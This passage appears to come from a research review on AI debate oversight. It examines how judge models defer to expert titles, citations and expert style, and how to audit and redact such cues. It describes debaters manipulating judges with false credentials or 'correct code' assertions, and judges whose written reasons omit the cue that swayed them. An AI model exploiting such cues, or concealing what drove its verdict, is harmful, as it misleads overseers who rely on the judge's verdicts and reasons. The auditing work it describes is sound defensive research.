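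Salerno and colleagues adapted the PCB case so that two experts with similar credentials relied on different rat studies, one sound and one flawed. The flawed study had no control group, gave the rats PCBs in a less realistic way and had not been peer reviewed. The 192 participants, all students, formed 32 juries. Half the juries heard lawyers attack only the experts' credentials, fees and testifying records. Before deliberating, these jurors rated the credibility of the expert with the sound study 4.6 out of 6 and that of the expert with the flawed study 4.9. Their verdicts still leaned towards the side with the sound study, so they may have taken in more about the research than their ratings suggest.

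Discussion did not reliably make these jurors more accurate. Those who least enjoyed effortful thinking became slightly less accurate, though this change fell just short of statistical significance. Discussion did improve accuracy in the other half of the juries, where cross-examination also exposed the flaws in the weaker study.

Across the 32 juries, 80% of comments about the experts concerned the substance of their testimony and only 14% concerned cues such as credentials or pay. Juries that spent more of their discussion on those cues were more likely to agree on the verdict the sound study supported, although the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.048). Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who already favoured the sound study used the cues to persuade those whom the science had not convinced. A cue that carries no information can therefore help a group reach the right answer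 if the people using it are already right, but a debate protocol cannot guarantee that they are.

Most jurors have no training in research methods. A judge model that can explain confounds may not share their weakness, but it would still have to notice one without being told to look.

### Experiments that found no effect on decisions

Several later experiments changed what people thought of an expert or a piece of research without changing what they decided. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (Parrott, Neal and colleagues, 2015), 136 students watched a five-minute video from the sentencing phase of a murder trial, in which a psychologist testified that the defendant was likely to be violent again. In one version the expert had better credentials, gave clearer and more substantial answers and claimed more expertise. The students rated this expert as more knowledgeable, by 39.8 to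 36.0 out of 50, but were no more likely to agree that the defendant was dangerous or to favour a death sentence.

Jurors also seemed to like the more knowledgeable expert less, although the difference did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that Parrott and colleagues had set. This may be because the script had the expert say "as far as I know I've never been wrong". Valez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a moderately confident expert persuaded jurors more than a highly confident one, perhaps because high confidence came across as arrogance. They also cite the Parrott experiment as evidence that jurors find knowledgeable experts more persuasive, although it did not find this.

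The null result has at least two plausible explanations. Parrott and colleagues suggest that once a court allows someone to testify as an expert, jurors assume the witness knows enough and pay little attention to further differences in knowledge. The students also heard only one expert, who testified briefly, so they may have had little need for a cue. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the same result from a judge that has to choose between two debaters whose arguments it can't follow.

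Martin and Moore (2018), in *Study of Juror Judgments*, report a similar result from experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer of Arizona State University. Schweitzer's mock jurors watched a video of a criminal trial involving fingerprints or bite marks and then deliberated. The forensic examiner's experience seemed to impress them more than scientific validation of the method did, but that experience did not seem to affect their verdicts. In another experiment, the examiner conceded that the analysis might contain errors. This made bite-mark evidence less persuasive but fingerprint analysis more credible, possibly because jurors already trusted fingerprints. If judge models react the same way, a debater that admits some uncertainty could gain credibility on topics where the judge already trusts the method.

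Most recently, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, 2026) asked 360 people, half of them with doctorates, to read short criminal cases, each with a summary of a memory study that supported the suspect. Both groups had more confidence in a study with about 1,000 participants than in one with about 10. Among laypeople in one of the experiments, average confidence was 53 out of 100 for the smaller study and 68 for the larger. Only those with doctorates rated replications and meta-analyses (which pool many studies) above single studies.

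None of this affected how guilty people thought the suspect was. Every case included research that favoured the suspect, so Wiechert and colleagues could not tell whether the research influenced judgements of guilt at all. But their results show that people can recognise stronger evidence without acting on it. An auditor who asks a judge model how credible it finds each debater may therefore learn little about the verdicts that training rewards.

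### The limits of mock trials

Researchers use mock trials because they can change one feature and assign people to versions at random. Valez and colleagues point out that real jurors can say what they think influenced them, but people are often wrong about this. It is hard to isolate the expert's effect from court records because so many things differ between trials.

Mock jurors are often unlike real ones. Participants in the Parrott experiment were 19 on average, and 81% were women. Most mock jurors also know that their decision has no consequences, see a much shorter trial than a real jury would and never deliberate. Much of the evidence also comes from a single fictional lawsuit, the PCB case. Cooper and colleagues, Cooper and Neuhaus, and Salerno and colleagues all used versions of it, so any peculiarity of that case could have affected all their results.

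Some of these differences matter less for AI debate than for courts. A judge model usually reads a fairly short text and decides alone, which is closer to what a mock juror does than to what a real juror does, who may sit in court for weeks and then deliberate with a group.

The lack of known right answers matters more. The 1996 experiment asked jurors whether PCBs had caused a fictional man's cancer. That question has no known answer, so the experiment cannot show whether strong credentials made jurors more or less accurate. Salerno and colleagues partly solved this by counting a verdict as accurate if it matched the sounder study, but even a sound study can be wrong. A debate experiment can use questions with known answers and directly measure how often a credential leads the judge to a wrong answer.

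### Where to expect the most deference

These experiments give designers most reason to worry about questions where the judge can't follow the arguments and has no firm view. If the judge gives a title a likelihood ratio of 2, the title raises its confidence from 50% to 67%, but only from 95% to about 97%. The risk is probably greater when a debater combines a title with jargon and the opponent replies in equally technical language, as the defence expert in the PCB trial always did. It is probably also greater when a reader can remember the flaw in an argument without seeing why it matters, as with the confound in the study of children's memories.

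An audit that used only questions the judge could answer on its own would miss most of this deference. A judge that already knew about the bleeding risk could reject the assertion that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together, whatever title the debater claimed, and still defer to the same title on a drug interaction it knew nothing about.

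## Measuring deference in a judge model

An auditor can measure a judge model's deference by showing it the same debate twice, moving a credential from one side to the other. Because the arguments stay the same, only the credential or chance can explain a different verdict. Researchers have run many versions of this swap test on language models. An expert label swayed some models strongly and others hardly at all, and a few were less likely to accept a claim when it came with a citation.

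### The swap test step by step

A full test has six steps:

1. Collect finished debates on questions with known answers, including plenty that the judge can't answer alone. Freeze the text, so that neither debater can react to the cue.
2. Have the judge decide each debate twice without any cue, to find out how accurate it is and how often its verdict changes by chance.
3. Attach the cue to side A and record the verdict, then move it to side B and record the verdict again. Do this with A's argument first and with B's first, because judge models often favour one position.
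4. Compute the verdict shift.
5. Repeat the test for easy and hard questions, for different subjects, and for each form of cue: a label, a cited authority and an expert style.
6. Check whether the judge's written reasons mention the cue.

Suppose side A wins 62 of 100 debates when it has the physician sentence and 44 of 100 when its opponent has it. The verdict shift is the difference, 18 points. If a coin flip decided which debater defended which answer, all 18 points are undue. A negative shift would mean that the sentence made the judge less likely to side with the debater who had it.

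Those 18 points could come from 18 debates in which the verdict switched to the side with the sentence and none in which it switched away, or from 28 switches to that side and 10 away from it. A judge with the second pattern is much less stable, so an auditor should report both counts. If the correct answers are known, the auditor can also compare the judge's accuracy when the sentence is on the right side, on the wrong side and absent.

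A larger shift on hard questions doesn't by itself mean that the judge gives the cue more weight there. If the judge states probabilities, the auditor can work out the weight directly. Moving a cue from B to A counts twice, once by helping A and once by no longer helping B, so the likelihood ratio the judge is using is

√(odds on A with the cue on A / odds on A with the cue on B)

A judge whose confidence in A rises from 33% to 67% has gone from odds of 1/2 to odds of 2, a ratio of 4. On an easier question, a rise from 69% to 90% is only 21 points, but the odds ratio is also about 4. If the ratio rises on hard questions, the judge is behaving as the two-route theory predicts for people who can't follow an argument.

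### Ruling out other explanations

Judge models sometimes change their verdicts by chance, which can look like deference. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced CALM, an early set of bias tests for judge models, in *Justice or Prejudice?*. For its authority test, they added an invented citation to one of two answers and counted how many verdicts changed. GPT-4 Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts in this test and 14.4% when they asked again about unaltered answers, so most of its changes could have been chance. ChatGPT changed 33.8%, against 9.4% on a repeat. The gap for the other four judges (GPT-4o, GLM-4, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2) fell in between. All six models are now outdated, but the comparison with a repeat run is still worth copying.

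The run without a cue also helps show whether a judge rewards experts or penalises novices. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether programs did what a task required. In their main results, which cover four of these models, a comment saying that an expert had written the code always changed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. A comment saying that a beginner had written it often had a larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 67.2% of correct JavaScript programs with no comment, 65.3% with the expert comment and 48.4% with the beginner comment. An auditor who compared only the expert and beginner comments would have found a difference of about 17 points and might have called it deference to experts, even though the expert comment did not raise the acceptance rate.

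The comment "correct code" had a far larger effect. It raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49.0% to 83.3%, and the share of incorrect ones from 16.5% to 41.9%. The comment asserts correctness rather than a credential, but a debater can do either just as easily. A judge that accepts any confident assertion has a wider problem than deference to experts, so the comment is a useful comparison.

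*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) examines how models revise their answers after another assistant disagrees. It separates ordinary drift between attempts from the effect of anonymous disagreement and the extra effect of an expert label. A debate audit can isolate the effect of a title in the same way by including a version in which the speaker introduces itself without one.

Measuring deference also requires counting ties and refusals. In one test in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, GPT-5.6 Terra assigned fault in a dispute over a dog and a cat, and blamed the dog's owner in 177 of 200 runs. When the prompt made that owner a prosecutor and the other party a police officer, the figure fell to 146 because the model more often declined to blame one party over the other. Among the runs where it blamed one party, it chose the dog's owner in all but one before the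 change and in every one after it, so an auditor who dropped the ties would have found no effect.

### Labels for who wrote an answer

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the swap test on six judge models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. All six are far weaker than today's best models. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text came with a sentence giving its supposed source as a human, a language model (LLM) or unknown. For GPT-4o on the factual questions, the researchers added a fourth label, "a human expert in the field".

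From highest to lowest, the labels ranked EXPERT, HUMAN, LLM, UNKNOWN. When one answer was labeled EXPERT and the other UNKNOWN, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points. Swapping HUMAN and UNKNOWN shifted them by 7.

With only 100 pairs, these figures are rough. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier version of the work, gives the underlying rates: GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it had the expert label and 44% when the other answer did. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

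1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.44 × 0.56/100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points, so the true shift could be anywhere from about 4 to 32. The real margin is probably smaller, because both sets use the same 100 pairs. It would be 7.5 points if 18 verdicts followed the label and none moved against it, and just under 12 if the counts were 28 and 10. Either way, chance is an unlikely explanation for the shift.

The 7-point shift for the human label is less certain. The researchers also did not compare EXPERT with HUMAN directly. The expert label's 11-point lead is the difference between two noisy shifts, with a margin of error of about 19 points if all the runs were independent. The evidence for the top of the ranking therefore comes from one old model and one small test.

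Other labels had much larger effects, especially on the stories:

| Judge model | HUMAN over LLM, stories | EDUCATED over UNEDUCATED, stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 46 |

Judging stories is partly a matter of taste, so a debate about drug interactions probably has more in common with the factual questions. On those questions, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama favored the HUMAN label over the LLM label by only 6 or 7 points. Labels for the writer's gender had no consistent effect but still produced shifts between about −6 and +4 points across the two datasets, which gives some idea of the noise. The human-over-LLM shifts are barely larger than that, although they are all in the same direction.

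A judge in these tests also had no information showing that the researchers had attached the labels arbitrarily. If one answer really had come from an expert and the other from an unknown source, the label would be some evidence for the expert's answer. An auditor can remove this reason for deferring by giving the judge the information it would have in the real protocol, for example that both debaters are copies of one model and that a coin flip assigned their sides.

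### The rank of an endorser

*Who Endorsed It?* tested whether 11 open models respond to degrees of expertise. Four were reasoning models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Phi-4-Reasoning, Olmo-3.1-32B-Think and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other seven were Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Olmo-3.1-32B. All 11 have at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models now available.

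Each multiple-choice question, in algebra, law or medicine, came in nine versions. One had no endorsement, and the other eight each added a one-line endorsement of an answer, without reasons. Endorsers at each of four ranks backed the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another. The results were clearest for the distilled DeepSeek model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where it scored 54.3% without an endorsement.

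| Endorser | Accuracy when the endorser is right | Accuracy when the endorser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The model's accuracy fell 35.6 points when a physician endorsed a wrong answer and 1.9 points when a first-year student did. It fell 12.7 points when the student endorsed the *right* answer, as if the model took a beginner's opinion as evidence against an option. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B also did worse in that case.

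Every rank was right equally often, so the differences down each column come from the title alone. The model could still be right to defer to a real physician. If the physician is right with probability *p*, and the model reacts as it did in the experiment, its accuracy will be 92.4*p* + 18.7(1 − *p*) percent. That exceeds its unaided 54.3% once *p* is above about 0.48. Many physicians would do better than that on medical exam questions, but a debater's unverified claim to be a physician doesn't guarantee that the debater would.

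The judge's confidence would not help anyone spot these mistakes either. When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, the entropy of the distilled model's answer probabilities fell by 0.261. Entropy falls when a model puts more of its probability on fewer options, so on average the model became more confident as it became less accurate.

The results for the reasoning models are somewhat doubtful because the researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, without letting it write out any reasoning first. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7% on MedQA without an endorsement, about the same as guessing among four options. Its accuracy then rose by 22 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Some of that change may come from adding a line to the prompt, regardless of its content, which is another reason to include a version without a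 title. The endorser was also a bystander whom nobody contradicted, unlike a debater, who has an opponent.

The effect of authority also varies by subject, but not consistently across studies. The models in *Who Endorsed It?* changed their answers more readily in algebra than in medicine. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found a different pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which scored answers instead of choosing them. An authority cue could lower the average score it gave from 5.84 to 5.05. The drop was 1.25 points on PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and nearly 1 point on MMLU (general knowledge), but the cue had little effect on social and reasoning questions. Auditors should therefore test for deference on the subjects the judge will handle.

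### Expert style and expert labels inside the model

Expert style is harder to swap than a label, because rewriting an argument can change what it claims. *Who Endorsed It?* offers indirect evidence that models process style and labels similarly.

The researchers took about 30 questions per subject and produced four correct answers to each, written in styles that ranged from low to high expertise. None named its writer's rank. They then recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer computes while the model reads a text. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the professor-style answers and subtracted the average for the high-schooler-style answers:

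*v* = average(professor style) − average(high-schooler style)

This difference, *v*, is a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that runs from the less expert style towards the more expert one. The researchers then subtracted *v* from the activations while the model answered questions with a labelled endorsement. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, this brought accuracy back towards normal when a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer. Adding *v* instead made low-ranked endorsers more persuasive. The method tended to work best in roughly the middle third of the model's layers.

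A vector built from writing style thus changed how the models responded to labels. If style and labels share part of their internal representation, a judge that responds to the label "physician" may also respond to an argument that merely sounds as if a physician wrote it, and an audit that tests only labels would miss that effect.

The evidence is a little less clear than it looks, because the vector may capture informativeness and identity along with style. One sample high-expertise answer describes the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a technology "derived from the bacterial immune system", while its low-expertise counterpart compares gene editing to find-and-replace in a word processor. The first sounds more expert but also gives more information. Another low-expertise answer begins "In my class, we talked about", which identifies the writer as a student without using a label.

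Subtracting *v* could also make a model less responsive to hints of every kind. To check, an auditor could subtract a random vector of the same size, and see whether subtracting *v* also reduces the benefit of a *correct* endorsement from a low-ranked source. The ordinary swap test needs only the verdicts, but these checks require the model's activations, which outsiders can't access for most commercial judges.

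### Citations that make models suspicious

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that a sign of authority can reduce a model's trust in a claim. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts that pair true and false claims from law, medicine, science and general knowledge with real and invented citations. The researchers tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Most of these models are small, and all trail the newest models. An eighth model, Qwen3-8B, checked each reply for hallucinations, or false statements.

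Citations raised every model's error rate, averaged over true and false claims. This error rate doesn't measure deference, because a model that defers to a citation will believe the claim more readily, so it should make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. But the highest error rates came from true claims with invented citations. The table shows what each combination would mean and where the models fell when the citation was invented.

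| Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims | Likely effect of the citation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rise | The model believes claims more (deference) | None |
| Rise | Fall | The model believes claims less (suspicion) | Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini |
| Rise | Rise | The model gets worse at telling true from false | Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B, Phi-4 Mini |
| Fall | Fall | The model gets better at telling true from false | None |

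DeepSeek V3.2's error rate rose by about 3 points on true claims and showed no clear change on false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an example of suspicion, since invented citations raised its error rate on true claims from 32.1% to 47.1% and lowered it on false claims by 6.5 points. Distrusting the citations was correct, but it added more errors on true claims than it removed on false ones.

The data don't fully support even this reading. Qwen3-8B gave each reply a single yes-or-no label, so a reply that accepted a true claim and then said something false about the source might have counted as an error. A swap test avoids this problem by recording which side the judge chose.

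The prestige of the journal made almost no difference. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 publication venues into four tiers, and each model's error rate varied by no more than 3.7 points across them, with no consistent trend. The citation's position mattered more. In most of the models, opening with "According to" and the source was among the most harmful formats, while a bare surname and year was usually the least harmful.

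This is very different from the steep hierarchy in *Who Endorsed It?*, but the two tests use different cues. "First-year medical student" explicitly signals little training, whereas a journal's name can sway a model only if the model has learned the journal's reputation. Mock jurors also responded to some marks of authority and not others, so an audit has to test each form of cue separately and allow for shifts in either direction.

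### When other speakers disagree

Most of these tests present a cue that nobody challenges. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) varied how much a model's peers agreed. It showed models peer answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and scored how strongly their own answers endorsed a falsehood, from 0 to 1. When all the peers were wrong, adding an authority label raised the average score from 0.255 to 0.397. When some peers were right and some wrong, the label made no clear difference (0.178 without it and 0.171 with it).

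Debate is closer to the mixed case, because one side always contradicts the other, while consultancy is closer to the unanimous case. The result gives some reason to expect less deference in debate, but it doesn't establish this, because peers giving conflicting answers is different from a debater attacking an opponent's argument.

A title can also change the behaviour of whoever holds it. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o, or two of DeepSeek R1, discuss which of two texts was better. One copy had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles, including Expert, Judge and Leader. To separate the effect of the title from the effect of what its holder said, the researchers took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second speaker's title. They measured how often the first speaker agreed with the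 second speaker's early choice.

On one set of texts, changing the second speaker's title to Expert raised DeepSeek R1's agreement after 12 turns from 90.0% to 98.3%. On another set, the same change lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 97.5% to 70.0%. This was partly because GPT-4o often rated the two texts equally when it had a title, and the first speaker didn't adopt that rating.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the authority effect comes more from titled agents holding their position than from listeners giving way. In the second set, the second GPT-4o speaker matched the first speaker's opening choice of text 91.3% of the time without a title, but only 65.0% of the time as an Expert. This matters less for debaters with assigned sides, but it could matter when several judge models discuss a verdict and only one has a title.

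### Whether the written reasons mention the cue

A judge's explanations may not reveal its deference, so reading them is an easier but unreliable way to detect it. Marioriyad and colleagues found that no judge mentioned source labels in more than 2% of its explanations. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the expert label, even though that label had moved its verdicts by 18 points.

The judges mentioned other labels more often. On the factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned the writer's education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 58%, while the other four judges did so in 7% or fewer. On the stories, Qwen3's rate fell to 13%, even though the education label shifted its verdicts by 74 points. Qwen3 also mentioned the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, yet swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed those verdicts. A judge's explanations therefore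 don't reliably show which cues affected its verdicts.

The test format may have made the judges less likely to mention the cue. They had to give their verdict first and a brief reason afterwards, so the explanation could only justify a choice already made. A judge that reasons before deciding may mention the cue more often and still be swayed by it. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) describes a history question that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly until the prompt added that a renowned Harvard professor preferred another answer. The model noted the professor's view, correctly reasoned that the professor's answer belonged to a later period, and deferred anyway. Ye and colleagues also found judges that openly favoured answers with invented citations.

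In step 6, an auditor should count mentions of the cue separately for the debates in which the verdict followed it. Frequent mentions in those debates are useful evidence of deference, but a lack of mentions doesn't rule it out, so the verdict shift remains the main measure.

### Newer judge models

The newest judges in these tests date from October 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reran CALM's tests on five judge models from that year, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It subtracted the verdict changes that chance would produce, and counted a bias only if the excess was more than 5 verdicts in 100. By that standard, three of the five judges had an authority bias, and all five did when the authority cue was on the better answer.

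If the judges already preferred the better answer, most of the changes in that version would have gone against the cue, which would indicate suspicion rather than deference. A count of changed verdicts can't distinguish the two, but a measure that included the direction of the shift could. Newer judges were no more resistant overall to the 12 kinds of bias in the study. Averaged over all 12, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

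*The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B in August 2026. In one scenario, two people with identical eye injuries blamed each other. When the scenario gave no occupations, every model treated the two alike in all 200 runs. When it made one person a surgeon and the other a painter, Grok blamed the painter in 193 runs, Qwen3 in 171 and Gemini in 146. Claude singled someone out in three runs, and GPT and Llama never did.

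The proposed explanation is that a painter might have swung a brush, while a surgeon has steady hands. If so, the models were using the occupations as clues to what happened, which isn't the same as trusting surgeons more. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by choosing credentials that suggest the speaker knows about the disputed facts but have no other bearing on them.

Cues can also interact. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to give a sleeping bag to one of two injured people, and it refused to choose in 19.5% of runs. When one of them had a medical report, it refused in 97%. When the occupations "surgeon" and "nurse" were added to the same report, it refused in 22%. Testing a title and a citation separately may therefore be a poor guide to how a judge responds to a debater that uses both.

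A judge with tools to check the work can still defer to claimed expertise. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false "expert" finding from an earlier screening. That judge scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

Even the most recent of these judges are older than the newest models, and results may not carry over from one version to the next. In the sleeping-bag scenario with both cues, Llama 3.3 70B nearly always favoured the nurse, who had no medical report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had earlier shown the same pattern, but Claude Sonnet 5 usually favoured the surgeon. An auditor therefore has to repeat the swap test whenever a new model replaces the judge.

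## Hiding credentials from the judge

If a swap test finds that a judge model defers too much to credentials, the designer can remove the credential cues before the judge reads the debate. Courts do this only partly. Many journals and conferences go further and hide authors' names from reviewers, and experiments on that practice show how much a name can matter.

### What courts keep from jurors

American courts normally let jurors hear an expert's qualifications, because jurors have to decide how much weight the testimony deserves. But courts limit bolstering, which means building up a witness's credibility before anyone has challenged it. Under Rule 608(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a side can't present evidence that its witness is a truthful person until the other side has attacked the witness's truthfulness. The UNC School of Government's *Impeachment* explains that under North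 Carolina's version of the rule, cross-examination suggesting that the witness is lying can count as an attack. The federal rule's drafters mainly wanted to save the time trials would lose if every witness came with others to vouch for them.

Rule 608(a) covers evidence of a witness's honesty, so it doesn't stop a lawyer from asking about degrees and experience. The treatise chapter *§ 22.02 Prohibition on Bolstering* classes an expert's qualifications as permissible bolstering. It also counts calling a witness "Doctor" instead of "Mister" as bolstering.

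Rule 403 lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A judge could use it to stop a lawyer from spending half an hour on an expert's prizes in an unrelated field. The jury will usually still hear about a relevant degree, because the danger has to outweigh its value by a wide margin. In a debate between copies of one model with randomly assigned sides, a title has no value as evidence, so even a small risk that it misleads the AI judge is reason enough to remove it.

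Rule 702 uses the word "expert", but in its 2000 notes, included in govinfo's *Rule 702* (2023), the committee saw much merit in keeping the word from jurors. It quoted Judge Charles Richey's two reasons: a court that calls a witness an expert may inadvertently put its "stamp of authority" on the witness's opinion, and the label may overwhelm jurors. The committee cited no experiment showing that the practice works. A debate designer can still follow it easily by keeping "expert" out of the protocol's own instructions, which a judge model has more reason to trust than anything a debater claims.

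### What happens when reviewers can't see names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's name affected reviews of a single finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, wrote the paper. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. The 313 reviewers in this comparison knew they were in a study but not what it was testing.

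| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Replacing Inoua's name with Smith's lowered the rejection rate by 43 percentage points. Compared with the version without a name, Smith's name lowered rejections by about 26 points and Inoua's raised them by about 17. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more inclined to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although every version contained the same data. An auditor therefore can't assume that a title has no influence on a judge's ratings of the arguments.

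The experiment doesn't show which reviewers were right, because it used only one paper and nobody knows how good that paper was. Smith really did co-write it, so his name may have been some evidence of its quality.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. They assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who couldn't. They estimated how much a famous author or prestigious affiliation improved a paper's odds of a favourable review from those who could see it, given the scores from those who couldn't. A famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. A paper that would otherwise have had a 30% chance of a favourable review would have a 41% chance with a famous author, 40% with a top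 university and 47% with a top company.

These estimates are less reliable than those of Huber and colleagues. Reviewers chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer and favoured papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they saw names. The scores from reviewers who couldn't see names were also a rough measure of quality, since two such reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). If famous authors' papers were better than those scores indicated, the difference would have appeared in the analysis as an effect of fame. *The role of author identities in peer review* also notes published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

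Hiding names may not make reviewers more accurate. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Timothy Pleskac and colleagues had each of 530 conference submissions assessed by at least three reviewers who saw author names and three who didn't. Neither group's ratings strongly predicted which submissions would later succeed, for example by leading to a publication. Differences between individual reviewers mattered far more than whether they saw names.

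Redaction should also be compulsory. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher encouraged authors to remove their names but didn't require it. More prestigious first authors were less likely to remove theirs. If debaters could choose, those with impressive titles would tend to keep them, and a judge could take a missing title as a sign that the debater had none.

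### Redacting a debate step by step

A designer can build the counterpart of blind review in five steps:

1. Remove titles and claims of identity or personal experience from both sides. Remove replies to them too, because "my opponent is no physician" gives away the claim. Keep citations that someone can check.
2. Replace the debaters' names with neutral labels, such as Side 1 and Side 2. Assign the labels and the speaking order at random in each debate.
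3. Have one model rewrite both sides in the same plain style. It should not know which answer is correct.
4. Have a different model list the claims in the original and in the rewritten text, then compare the lists. If a claim has vanished, appeared or changed in strength, repeat step 3.
5. Show the judge only the rewritten debate, and keep the original for audits.

Step 3 is included because removing labels may not be enough. The steering experiment on endorsements suggested that models' representations of expert style and expert labels overlap.

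Suppose the debater defending the wrong answer about warfarin writes: "Speaking as a board-certified physician, I prescribe this combination routinely. The pharmacokinetic interaction is clinically negligible, and the INR typically remains within therapeutic range." The INR is the standard clotting test for people taking warfarin.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove identity claims | "The pharmacokinetic interaction is clinically negligible, and the INR typically remains within therapeutic range." |
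| 2. Anonymise | The same text, from "Side 2" |
| 3. Rewrite, first attempt | "The two drugs do not interact, and clotting tests usually stay in the target range." |
| 4. Check the meaning | Failed. The original denies only that the drugs much affect each other's levels in the body. The rewrite denies any interaction. |
| 3. Rewrite, second attempt | "The two drugs change each other's levels in the blood too little to matter, and clotting tests usually stay in the target range." |
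| 4. Check the meaning | Passed |
| 5. Judge | The judge reads this version beside the opponent's, in the same style. |

The first rewrite would have harmed the side that wrote the passage, because that side's actual claim is narrower and easier to defend than "the two drugs do not interact". The second rewrite is fair to that side and makes the weakness of its argument easier to see. The opponent argues that ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and hampers platelets, and neither blood levels nor a normal clotting test rules that out.

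### Why average accuracy may not change

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested anonymising answers in discussions without a separate judge, where models revise their own answers after reading a peer's. The usual prompt labelled each earlier answer as the model's own or another agent's. The anonymised prompt listed the answers in random order without attribution.

On medical exam questions where the two answers differed, Qwen2.5 32B switched to its peer's answer 80% of the time with the usual prompt and kept its own 19% of the time. With the anonymised prompt, the figures were 51% and 49%. It abandoned right answers for wrong ones 64.3% less often, but corrected wrong answers only 14.9% less often. Even so, accuracy stayed much the same with anonymised prompts across the models and benchmarks that Choi, Zhu and Li compared.

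They also gave some agents different roles. Other agents adopted an answer 52% of the time when it came from an agent playing a doctor and 64% of the time when it came from a generic assistant. These rates are weak evidence about the effect of titles, because the usual prompt described a peer's answer only as another agent's opinion.

Hiding titles in a debate can remove their influence on the judge without changing its average accuracy. Suppose one side in each debate claims a title, which raises that side's chance of winning by 9 percentage points. A judge that would be right 70% of the time without titles is then right 79% of the time when the right side has the title and 61% when the wrong side does. If the two cases are equally common, the judge's average accuracy is 70%, the same as when titles are hidden.

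If the wrong side has the title in 80% of debates, accuracy drops to about 65%, and redaction brings it back to 70%. An auditor who assigns titles at random and looks only at average accuracy would miss this benefit. Redaction also stops the judge from rewarding titles during training, whichever side uses them.

### Testing for leaks

After redaction, the auditor needs to check whether the debate still reveals which side had the credential. A leakage test does this by using a classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, to predict that side from the redacted text. If the redaction worked, the classifier should do no better than chance.

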